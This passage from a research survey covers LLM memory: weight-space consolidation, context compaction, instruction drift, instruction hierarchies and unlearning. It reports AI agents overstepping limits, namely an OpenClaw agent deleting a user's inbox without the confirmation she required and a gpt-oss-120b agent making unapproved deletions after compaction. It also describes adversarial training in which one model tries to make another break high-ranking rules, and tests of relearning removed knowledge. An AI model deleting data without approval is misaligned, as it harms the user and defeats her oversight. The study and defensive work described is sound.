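These experiments vary the old half of the mixture but don't test whether the new material has to be repeated. Cortex goes through its examples 30 times for each updated fact. Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, present CLAM, a system that does without repetition. A second network reads the language model's internal states during each conversation with a user and keeps a summary of fixed size. A learned gate controls how much of the summary each new conversation overwrites. The network then turns the final summary into a set of small weight changes in one step, so the model needs no further training for that user. The second network learned to do this through context distillation on up to 900,000 synthetic examples.

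CLAM also searches the old conversations and puts relevant passages in the context, so it has both kinds of memory. On LoCoMo, a test with questions about long conversations, three small models had the following accuracies:

| Base model | Weight changes alone | Search alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21.9% | 40.6% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.0% | 40.6% | 51.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 47.7% | 55.3% |

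The weight changes helped most when the search had missed the relevant passage, adding 12 to 15 points, which seems to be what the theory of two complementary stores predicts. However, one of Suri and Manocha's controls casts doubt on how much the weight changes store. When they discarded the summary after every conversation, so that nothing could accumulate, Gemma and Qwen still scored about 17% with the weight changes alone, and Mistral scored 24.1%, slightly more than before. Without any weight changes or search, the models scored below 4% on a subset of the questions. Much of the gain may therefore come from the models getting better at answering this kind of question in general, which Chlon and Huang would call prior repair.

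Single-pass methods also have trouble with larger amounts of material. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a small Qwen3 model, Doc-to-LoRA, an earlier single-pass system, had a consolidation rate of 95% for one fact at a time, which was better than Cortex. For 50 facts together, its rate was 24%, while both versions of Cortex stayed above 80%. So repetition isn't strictly necessary for transfer, but methods that use it have transferred much more. Single-pass methods also involve repetition at an earlier stage, because the networks that write the weight changes had to be trained at length first.

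### Summaries compared with weight updates

A developer who doesn't train the model has to fit a long history into its context, and many coding assistants do this with compaction. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) compared compaction with weight updates on ten artificial conversations about software projects, each 50,000 to 65,000 tokens long. For compaction, they replaced the conversation with a summary a sixth as long, added a new conversation of about 60,000 tokens on the same project, and did this three times. They then tested Qwen2.5-7B on facts from the original conversation.

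For the weight updates, Claude Sonnet 4 extracted facts from all four conversations and wrote about 20 short exchanges for each fact, or about 18,000 exchanges per project. The model trained on these exchanges then had to answer without any context.

| Condition | User's preferences | Lessons from mistakes | Project facts | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No context | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
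| Three rounds of compaction | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| Weight update | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| Full original conversation in context | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

The first round of compaction caused most of the loss, lowering the score from 90.1% to 43.2%. Preferences survived best, probably because users repeat them and summaries tend to keep explicit instructions. A configuration value mentioned only once is easy to leave out, and later rounds can't recover it.

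The comparison favors the weight updates because the facts for training came from the full transcripts, while each round of compaction used only the previous summary and the latest conversation. A fairer comparison would use a file of the same extracted facts. There were about 920 per project, so at 30 tokens each they would take up fewer than 30,000 tokens, less than the original conversation. The model might do very well with these facts in context.

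The study also can't show whether weight updates survive further updates. Dennis and colleagues trained a new set of weight changes each time, using facts from every conversation so far, so new training never had the chance to damage an earlier update. They didn't test the model's general abilities afterward. Updating the weights every night, as they propose, would mean either keeping all the old material and training a new set of changes on it each time, or training in sequence and facing the losses that Zhang and colleagues measured without replay.

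### Selection and borrowed terms

The theory's claim about selection has much less support than its claim about mixing. In the teacher, student and notebook model, absorbing everything improves recall but can make predictions about new cases worse. Dennis and colleagues trained on everything they could extract, including facts that came up only once, and recall was good. They didn't test whether the model got worse at judging unfamiliar projects. Cortex learned only from games the model had won, but Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with training on all of its games.

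The most direct evidence is in *CAMR*, where one component can ignore a new example. Removing this option worsened performance on every task. This result doesn't test whether the predictable part of experience is the right part to keep. Researchers could test that by taking a company's support conversations, some with mistakes in them, and training one model on all of them and another only on answers that recur. The theory predicts that the first model will remember the old conversations better and the second will handle new customers better.

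Many of these systems borrow their vocabulary from the brain theory, but this isn't evidence for the theory. Suri and Manocha compare CLAM's weight changes to the slow store, although CLAM writes them in a single pass. Dennis and colleagues compare their nightly training to sleep, but unlike a brain, their system starts with fresh connections every night and relearns its whole history.

*EVAF* (Han, 2026) borrows more of the theory, with a fast store, a slow store and a gate that admits only experiences that are both surprising and emotionally charged. Kumaran and colleagues' idea that the hippocampus favors important experiences might justify such a gate, but in Sun and colleagues' account the slow store should absorb what is predictable. The results don't help decide between these two views. In the main test with GPT-2, the trained model reproduced details of a persona in 54% of cases and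 the untrained one in 1%, but the standard deviation was 44 points over only four runs, and the difference was not statistically significant. On longer streams of text, the gate made the results more consistent but did not raise the average.

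## How long an instruction keeps its effect

Most instructions people give a model never reach its weights, so they can work only while they are in the context. Suppose the retailer tells its assistant to ask a manager before refunding more than $500, and three hours into a session the assistant refunds $800 without asking. The rule may still be in the context but have too little influence on the model. Compaction may have replaced the early messages with a summary that leaves the rule out. Or a trained habit of giving customers what they ask for may have overridden the rule. The retailer needs to know which of these happened, because putting the rule back won't help much if it was in the context all along.

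### Instruction drift

Early chatbots could stop following a system prompt after a few exchanges. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as one to reply in French or one to be joyful. The 100 prompts also covered answer formats, facts to remember and personas. In each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a program scored the answer. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less as the rounds went on. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it had never seen, presumably because it imitated the other copy's messages.

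The researchers suspected that the system prompt was losing attention. In an attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the prompt's share of attention stayed nearly level while the model wrote an answer, then dropped sharply between turns. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, a 100-token prompt's share would instead fall gradually, from 10% after 1,000 tokens to 1% after 10,000. Raising the attention to the prompt made the model follow it more consistently but somewhat reduced its performance.

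Lost attention is probably not the whole explanation. *DIAL* (2026) tested a method that pushes a model's internal state toward a requested concept at every token, so it doesn't rely on attention to an early message. Its score for expressing the concept still fell from 1.13 at the second turn of a conversation to 0.69 at the tenth. An instruction given once in the first message did much worse and had almost no effect by the tenth turn. The text that builds up during a conversation may itself make the model follow the instruction less. The method weakened less after training on long contexts.

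Drift still affects recent models. *SEQUOR* (2026) used 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each, with constraints taken from real conversations, and found that models followed the constraints less accurately as the conversations got longer.

### Rules that a model can state but does not follow

A model that breaks a rule can often still state it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models rules such as answering in exactly three bullet points, then asked questions that invited longer answers. At each test, they made two copies of the conversation, asking the next question in one and asking the model to state the rule in the other. The answer to the question passed only if it dealt with the question and followed the rule. The models failed 79 of 875 tests but could still state the rule in 70 of those failures (88.6%). Excluding Gemini-3.1-Pro, which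 had 47 of the failures, the share was still 84.4%.

Most of these failures had little to do with the length of the conversation, since the models passed 90.9% of the tests at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Some also occurred even though the model remembered the instruction. In a longer test of six models on numerical rules, the models could state the rule every time at turn 50 but followed it in only 79.2% of cases. All five failures were mistakes in counting within the answer.

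*Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found much larger differences between models. It gave them research briefs with strict constraints and pressed them to revise their ideas over several turns. The share of these conversations in which a model restated the constraints correctly but broke one ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the results, and a second judge, GPT-5.4, gave every model a higher rate.

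Chlon and Huang would count such cases as decoding loss, because the information is available but the model fails to use it. A reminder often fixes this, but better storage would not. When Zhu and Yuan restated the rule, between 53% and 100% of failed cases recovered fully, depending on the model.

### The inbox incident

In February 2026, an agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Fortune). Yue was using OpenClaw, an agent that can manage email and calendars, on a Mac mini at home. After it had worked for weeks in a test inbox, she gave it access to her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

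Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, wrote that the full inbox was too large for the prompts that had kept the agent in check during the trial. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributed the loss of Yue's instruction to compaction. Fortune reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central reported that it deleted a large part. Both reports rest on Yue's own account, but researchers have since produced the same failure in an experiment.

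### Rules lost in summaries

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. The agent could list, read and delete emails. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the system replaced it with a summary and sent the agent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion.

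| Stage | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
| --- | --- |
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule repeated in the next message | 13 of 100 |

The before-and-after comparison is not quite fair, because the agent received the message to continue only after compaction. It is more informative to compare sessions by whether the summary kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept it (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped it (37%). The effective sample is smaller than 100, because the sessions came from 20 random starting points, each with five wordings of the last message. Repeating the rule may have helped only partly because some summaries had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

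The researchers then inserted 15 different rules into long records of chats, tool use and online research. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. Users could make a rule more likely to be kept by calling it important, repeating it or stating it late in the session, but none of these worked reliably. Summarizing earlier helped more. On the tool-use records, the better systems kept about 90% of the rules when they summarized only 10,000 tokens.

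The best remedy was to store the rules separately. A small model read each user message and copied any standing rule into a list, which the system attached to the summary. The list retained 90.3% to 95.1% of the rules. On questions with two possible actions, one of which broke the rule, the share of correct choices rose from about 54%, hardly better than guessing, to 93% to 96%. Telling the summarizing model to preserve constraints helped much less, and on the chats the model still kept fewer than 40% of them.

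Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied stronger models on longer jobs. In one test, agents had to rebuild existing software without copying it, using the internet or deriving their work from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the summarizing prompt included an instruction to list constraints that should persist. Each summary replaces the last, so a rule that is dropped once cannot return. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Part of the rise may therefore reflect which models needed the most summaries.

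Losing the rules hardly affected the agents' scores. For the two models with million-token windows, compacting earlier made no measurable difference to scores. An agent that forgets its progress can reread its files, but it can't recover the rules that way because they existed only in the context. The study also found no evidence that losing the rules made agents cheat, since the observed cheating began before the first summary.

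In 44 real coding sessions, 81% of the users' requirements survived the next summary. This is much better than 17%, but many of these requirements described the software itself, and an agent needs those to continue its work. Summaries lost only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build. They lost 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone, which is about six times as many. Wang and colleagues tested only rules that were separate from the task, and they put them in long records that were often stitched together from several conversations. Yue's instruction was about how to work, and even at the better rates about a third of such instructions would disappear at each summary. (In Dennis and colleagues' comparison of summaries with weight updates, details mentioned only once were also easy to lose.)

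Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can keep cleaning an inbox without the rule about asking first, so a summary that is good enough for continuing the work can still omit limits like that one.

### Trained habits and the ranking of instructions

Some instructions fail because they conflict with behavior the model learned in training. For example, Liu and colleagues' model usually failed to apply a new rule that overrode part of the company policy it had been trained to follow.

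Such habits can also arise by accident. *Where the goblins came from* (2026), by OpenAI, describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly put goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A reward meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality that OpenAI offered had also favored metaphors about creatures. 9to5Mac reported that the habit outlasted the personality option. OpenAI used an instruction to stop Codex, its coding agent, from mentioning goblins in its answers. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026), the company also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. An instruction can suppress a trained habit in the sessions that include it, but OpenAI had to change its training to address the cause.

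A more serious problem is following the user when the system prompt forbids it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models conflicting instructions about format and style. Some models favored the system prompt, some favored the user, and for others the source of an instruction made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 13.2% of cases. Shifting its internal state along a direction that predicted which instruction it would follow raised this to 53.0%, though the researchers tried this on only four conflicts.

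Developers now train models to rank instructions by source. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the order used at OpenAI, which puts system messages first, followed by messages from the application's developer, messages from the user and results from tools. Let B be the set of acceptable answers so far, and C the set of answers that the next source in the order would allow. The model should then update B as follows:

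new B = the answers in both B and C, if there are any; otherwise B stays the same

Suppose the system message limits refunds to 14 days. If the customer asks for a reply in French, the model can follow both instructions, so it should explain the limit in French. If the customer demands that the model approve a refund after 30 days, it can't follow both and should ignore the demand.

In training on this order, one model tries to make another break a high-ranking rule. Each exercise has a simple rule, such as including the word "kiwi", and a program that checks whether the answer follows it. The attacking model writes a lower-ranking message, then tests and revises it within a fixed number of attempts. The other model answers the final message several times, and training reinforces the answers that pass. Because a model could do well in some exercises by refusing everything, others contain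 harmless requests that only look forbidden, and refusing those counts as a failure.

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After the training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct ranking, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to human attackers | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe answers with a safety policy in the prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| System message against developer message | 86% | 86% |
| Wins against the older model o1 in ordinary chats | 71% | 66% |

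This is a sensible way to combine weights and context. Training gives the model a general tendency to prioritize system messages, while the specific rule stays in the prompt, where the operator can change it immediately. The gains came with a small loss in chat quality and did not extend to every kind of conflict. Ranking instructions also doesn't help once compaction has removed a rule, because the model can rank only the instructions still in its context.

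### Memories that last too long

Information can also stay in use for too long. Many assistants save facts about a user, such as that the user is vegetarian, and insert them into the context of every later session. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on cases where this does harm. In half of the cases, a memory from one area of life could intrude on another, as when something about a user's schooling affects an answer about health. The other half paired a neutral question with a stored belief or trait that might lead the model to agree with the user. The median failure rate was 53% for the first kind and 97% for the second.

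These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers searched for cases that made three models fail and then tested the best ones on three others. But the results show that models are bad at ignoring a memory in their context. The researchers also included 100 questions for which the model needed its memories, since deleting them all would be a poor solution. GPT-5.2 had the fewest harmful failures, but Claude Opus 4.5 was better at using relevant memories.

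A system could avoid many of these failures by fetching a memory only when it is relevant, but standing instructions need to stay in the context all the time. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to begin every answer with the letter O. It applies to a question about law and to one about paint, although its wording resembles neither. The system in the paper therefore keeps instructions at the start of the context and retrieves past exchanges by their similarity to the current question. When the researchers removed the separate store for instructions, the score for following them fell from 8.18 to 1.95. They tested small models of up to 7 billion weights, and larger ones might lose less.

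### What the comparison with the brain adds

Complementary learning systems theory also supports separate storage. A system that learns what many experiences have in common tends to lose their details, so information that is mentioned only once but still matters needs to be stored separately. A summary also tends to lose details, but it isn't a slow store because it stays in the context and doesn't change the weights.

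The match is also loose because the brain theory separates memories by how quickly they form and how much they overlap, whereas Hong and colleagues separate text by whether it applies always or only sometimes. The hippocampus recalls an experience from a cue, but a rule about asking first has to work even when nothing in the latest message cues it. Working memory is a better model for such a rule because it can keep a goal active throughout a task.

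Engineers could arrive at the design without either comparison. Wang and colleagues could justify their list by counting the rules that summaries dropped, and Hong and colleagues could justify theirs by noting that an instruction doesn't have to resemble the questions it applies to. The brain theory gives a reason to expect the design to work, but engineers can't use it to decide which sentences belong on the list or when to remove them.

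### Revoking a rule

A rule is easiest to remove when it is in a system prompt, because the operator can delete the line before the next session. Removing it within a session is harder, because the old rule and the answers that followed it remain in the context. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) points out that earlier research measured whether valid rules stop working, but not whether revoked rules keep working. Its test for coding assistants uses programs to check after every turn whether the assistant continues behavior that the user no longer requires.

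Separate storage can make this problem worse. Zhu and Yuan tried a method that reinserts the stored rule into the context at each turn. When the user had replaced the rule but the stored copy had not been updated, the models followed the old rule in 74.3% of cases. Updating the copy reduced this to zero. A list of rules therefore needs a reliable way to delete entries as well as add them. Ranking the rules doesn't solve this, because a rule's rank doesn't show whether the user has withdrawn it. *When Instructions Change* (2026) instead trains models with 4 to 32 billion weights to track which instructions are active at each turn.

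A trained-in rule survives any number of summaries, but it is the hardest to revoke. The developer has to train the model again or give it a contrary instruction in every session, as OpenAI did with the goblins. The retailer should therefore keep its refund period and its $500 limit in the system prompt, outside the part of the context that compaction rewrites. Training makes more sense for dispositions that hardly anyone will want to remove, such as respecting system messages or asking before an irreversible step.

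Neither approach is reliable enough for actions that would do serious damage. Even when the rule was repeated after compaction, the agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. An email program that deletes nothing until the user presses a button would have protected Yue's inbox no matter what the agent had forgotten.

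## Whether knowledge can be removed from a model

Removing knowledge from a model can require more than revoking a rule, which only requires that the model stop following it. Suppose the retailer has fine-tuned its assistant on old support conversations, and a customer whose home address appears in one of them asks the company to delete the address. The company could try to erase the address from the weights, so that nothing in them depends on it, or settle for stopping the assistant from stating it. It might also have to keep the address from re-entering the context, for example when software fetches the old conversation into a new session. A method that achieves one of these aims can fail at the others.

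### A standard unlearning objective

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some piece of knowledge. Ideally, the result would match a model trained from scratch without the material. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so most methods approximate it with two sets of examples. The forget set shows what the model should lose, and the retain set shows what it should keep. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the usual objective:

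total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

Training lowers the total loss, in which λ sets the weight of the retain loss. In the simplest version, called gradient difference, the forget loss is the ordinary prediction loss with a minus sign, so training makes the model assign lower probability to the forget set and higher probability to the retain set.

The minus sign causes trouble because the ordinary loss for a token with probability p, −ln p, has no upper limit. Suppose λ is 1 and the assistant already gives the address a probability of only 1%. Pushing this down to 0.01% lowers the total loss by 4.6, enough to offset a fall from 90% to 0.9% in the probability of a correct answer that the model should keep. Negative preference optimization (NPO) reduces this problem by pushing less as the forgotten answer becomes less likely. Another method, RMU, pushes the model's internal state in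 a random direction whenever the model processes text from the forget set, rather than acting on the output directly.

*ShadowBench* (2026) reports severe damage from training with the minus sign and no retain set. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's perplexity on the forgotten answers rose from 2.5 to 48 billion. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Random guessing among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000, so the training had made the answers far less likely than chance. The model's accuracy on a general check also fell from 100% to 48%. Qwen3-8B kept more of its abilities, but it also kept 58% to 69% accuracy on associations with the subjects it was supposed to forget.

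### Damage to neighboring knowledge

The network with two weights shows why removal tends to harm other knowledge. After learning that (1,1) gives 1 and (1,0) gives 0, it has the weights (0, 1). Suppose we make it forget the first fact by bringing the output for (1,1) to 0, again with the smallest possible change to the weights.

| Step | Weights | Output for (1,1), to forget | Output for (1,0), to keep |
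| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Remove the first fact | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Repair the second fact | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

Removing the first fact damages the second because both use the first weight. Repairing the second fact then restores half of the first, even though the repair does not include the first fact. Alternating removal and repair would eventually reach (0, 0), which satisfies both aims.

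In a large network, the damage from one small step of this kind is approximately

rise in retain loss = step size × (forget gradient · retain gradient)

A gradient lists how strongly each weight affects a loss, and the dot product of two gradients is large when the same weights affect both losses in the same direction. *Confess What You Know* (2026) measured this overlap during unlearning and found that, within the forget set, it was small for facts the model had memorized and much larger for facts it had never seen. Most of the damage therefore came from training the model to forget facts it didn't know. A company could avoid some of this damage by first checking which facts its model has memorized.

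Some harm to other knowledge seems hard to avoid, however. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), NPO lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 22.9 points on the forget set and 15.8 on the retain set. Gradient difference lowered the retain-set score by only 1.5 points, but it lowered the forget-set score by only 6.3. Cortex's suppression of whole subjects also did the most harm to neighboring ones.

### Return through the context

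If context and weights are separate stores, a user should still be able to supply in context what a developer has removed from the weights. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this limits even perfect unlearning. In their example, a model knows that a tiger is a big, striped cat and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. After the developer removes everything about tigers, a user can define a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again because it still knows what "big", "striped" and "cat" mean. Removing those concepts too would damage what it knows about zebras. They call this return of knowledge "ununlearning", and conclude that a developer who wants to keep a model from using certain knowledge must also filter its inputs and outputs.

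Their argument is conceptual, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, after filtering out biology text used as a stand-in for knowledge of biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a classifier then reviewed some of them. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a final training stage. The filtered models performed at chance level when judging possible answers to questions on the subject one at a time, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

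The researchers then used 1,000 paper abstracts to create a multiple-choice test, which the models took with and without the relevant abstract in the context. The filtered models did well with the abstract, which supports the prediction. But the researchers had designed the questions to be trivial for a nonexpert with the abstract. The test therefore shows that the models could find an answer in the abstract, but not that they could use the material as well as a model that had learned the subject.

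Hints can help with harder tasks too. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tested three models that had unlearned 20 famous algorithms. Without hints, there were nine that none of the models recovered. More detailed hints in the context raised the recovery rate for all three models, and with one level of hints, the unlearned versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct did better on average than the original model.

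Some methods stop a model from using knowledge in either its weights or its context. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that text on a forbidden subject scrambles its internal state. Filtered models trained this way resisted answering even when the abstract was in the context. Standard unlearning can have a similar effect by accident. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) gives the example of an author from Karachi. After unlearning with NPO, a model placed her childhood in Tokyo even when the context contained the right information, and after RMU it produced gibberish. Adding a training goal that preserved the use of context restored the correct answer.

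The prediction therefore holds for knowledge that a model never learned, but not always for knowledge that it has learned to suppress. A filtered model has nothing to suppress, so it can still read about the subject. Suppression changes processing that the model also needs for reading about the subject. This fits the evidence from small transformers that a model can use some of the same parts to draw on its context and its weights. Both the two-store view and the one-system view can explain the success with filtered models. On the one-system view, removal lowers the prior odds of an answer, but enough evidence in the context can still outweigh them.

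O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could train a model without sensitive material and supply that material in context only to users it trusts.

### Hiding knowledge with a prompt

The opposite approach leaves knowledge in the weights and uses the context to hide it. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju tried this in *In-Context Unlearning* (2023) on models fine-tuned for tasks such as classifying reviews. To hide the effect of a training example, they put it at the start of the prompt with a wrong label, followed by two to six other examples with correct labels. The wrong label was meant to lower the model's confidence to what it would have been without the training example.

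The measure of success was how well a statistical test could tell, from the model's confidence, that it had trained on an example. In the main experiments, the prompt hid training examples better than gradient ascent on the weights in 14 of 16 comparisons. On a question-answering task with ten examples to hide, the prompt lowered the test's detection rate from 2.5% to 1.4%, where 1% would be chance. But the rate had little room to fall, and the prompt also lowered the model's accuracy from 72.2% to 60.3%.

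*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that producing wrong outputs isn't forgetting. The method also leaves the weights unchanged, so its effect ends when the prompt is removed. A retailer using this method would have to keep the customer's record and send it with every call. Pawelczyk and colleagues present the method as a temporary patch until a company can update its model, and warn that somebody might extract the prompt.

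### Telling erasure from suppression

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of erasure. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it had instead dated from 1949 and that the model had learned that year. If unlearning really erases the date, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. In symbols,

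I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the true answer, θ the trained weights, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger measured whether forgotten facts returned after further training on other facts that gave no clue to them. Facts that return must still have been in the weights. For facts from pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same training. For invented birthdays learned in fine-tuning, the figure was below 35% for two of the three methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays got up to 31% right, so those two methods may have removed most of the information. Experiments on recently added facts can therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is. In *Are We Really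 Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticize tests of unlearning in models that process images because the tests rely on such facts.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) showed that the right outputs don't prove that knowledge has been erased. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A new network with random starting weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's old weights had kept a trace of Korean that had almost no effect on its outputs.

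This suggests a remedy, which is to suppress the knowledge first and then train a fresh network to copy the suppressed model. A cheaper version resets the weights only partly:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random numbers

Training then repairs the damaged model by matching the suppressed model's outputs. A higher α slows relearning but requires more compute for the repair. In Lee and colleagues' small experiments, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute. On Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, the method also slowed relearning but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by about 5%. Lee and colleagues suspect they used too little data to repair that model.

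The newest evaluations compare unlearned models with models whose history is known. *Compared to What?* (2026) built reference models that knew the facts, had never learned them, or knew them but suppressed them. After NPO, simple classifiers found no more trace of the facts in the unlearned model's internal state than in that of a model that had never learned them. But the unlearned model relearned the facts much faster and gave the correct answers far lower probabilities. Those low probabilities are also a trace of the facts. For example, if a model with no information gives each month about an 8% chance of being a customer's birth month, and the unlearned model gives March 0.1%, March is probably the answer.

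*Deletion You Can Check* (2026) compared several approximate methods with exact retraining. It required that the deleted examples be undetectable as training data, the change be specific to them, and the model stay useful. No method met all three conditions. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reported a better result with the method JensUn++. The removed knowledge didn't return when the models trained further on harmless material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), such training tended to bring forgotten content back, though training on related material is a harder test.

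Filtering has worked best so far. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. They acknowledge that this is still not a lot of training. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect during further training on ordinary Wikipedia text. Filtering may also work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering single tokens instead of whole documents. In their largest models, this reduced medical ability about as much as dividing the training compute by 7,000 would.

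### Savings and recovery in brains

Psychologists have used relearning to detect hidden memories since Hermann Ebbinghaus's experiments of 1885. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* gives his formula:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

If a person takes 20 minutes to learn a list and 5 to relearn it, the savings are 0.75, even if they could recall none of the list before relearning it. Neural networks also show savings. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), speech models that had switched from German to another language, as children adopted abroad do, later relearned German faster than models without that early experience learned it.

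Deeb and Roger's result also has a close parallel in people. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* describes an experiment in which people learned the letter positions on an unusual keyboard and partly forgot them. Relearning some positions brought back others they hadn't practiced again. This has the same explanation as the recovery of old associations in Hinton and Plaut's network.

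Whether relearning some forgotten items helps restore the others depends on how the network forgot them. Stone and Jupp (2008, *Falling towards Forgetfulness*) proved that, in simple linear networks, relearning some items helps the others if the weights have drifted at random but harms them if the weights have decayed toward zero. Lee and colleagues' partial reset also shrinks the weights toward zero, and they found that shrinking alone, without adding random numbers, can work. The proof doesn't cover language models, but it may help explain why their method resists relearning better than methods that only adjust outputs.

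Much forgetting in animals also looks like suppression or failed recall. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, adult mice that had forgotten a shock from infancy froze in fear when researchers used light to activate the hippocampal cells that had been active during the shock. Animals can stop fearing a tone after hearing it many times without a shock, but *The computational nature of memory modification* notes that the fear can return with time, or when the animal goes back to the place where it learned the fear.

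Amnesia from hippocampal damage is a poor analogy for unlearning. It mainly removes recent memories and spares old general knowledge, whereas a developer usually wants to remove one subject from the slow store, the weights, and leave everything else intact.

The comparison also fails because developers can do things with weights that nobody can do with a brain. They can run a relearning test on a copy of the model, while testing how quickly a person relearns a list teaches the person the list again. They can inspect every weight, and they can train a second model on filtered data to see how fast a model learns the removed material for the first time. But copying also makes removal harder, because a company that has published a model's weights can't erase anything from other people's copies.

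### What would count as proof

A recovery test can show that erasure failed, but not that it succeeded, because a different test might still bring the knowledge back. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tried to certify removal without a retrained model for comparison, but in 12 of 45 cases a model that only lowered the scores of the forgotten answers could pass its output tests. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) used an internal measurement, which predicted which models would relearn most but was hardly better than chance at predicting which facts would return. It therefore could not establish whether a particular fact, such as a customer's address, was gone.

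A mathematical guarantee would be stronger. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes certified unlearning, which limits how far the unlearned model can differ from a retrained one. For every possible set of resulting models,

probability after unlearning ≤ e^ε × probability after retraining + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no result is more than about 11% more likely under one procedure than under the other. But most methods with such a guarantee require a loss with a single valley, which large neural networks don't have.

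The best available proof that a language model lacks some knowledge is a record of how it was trained. The developer would have to show that it trained the model from random weights on data without the material, and that the model didn't acquire the material from another model. Outsiders would need access to that record, because even retraining from scratch doesn't demonstrate removal to an outside observer, as *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out. The model might still infer a missing fact from others it has learned.

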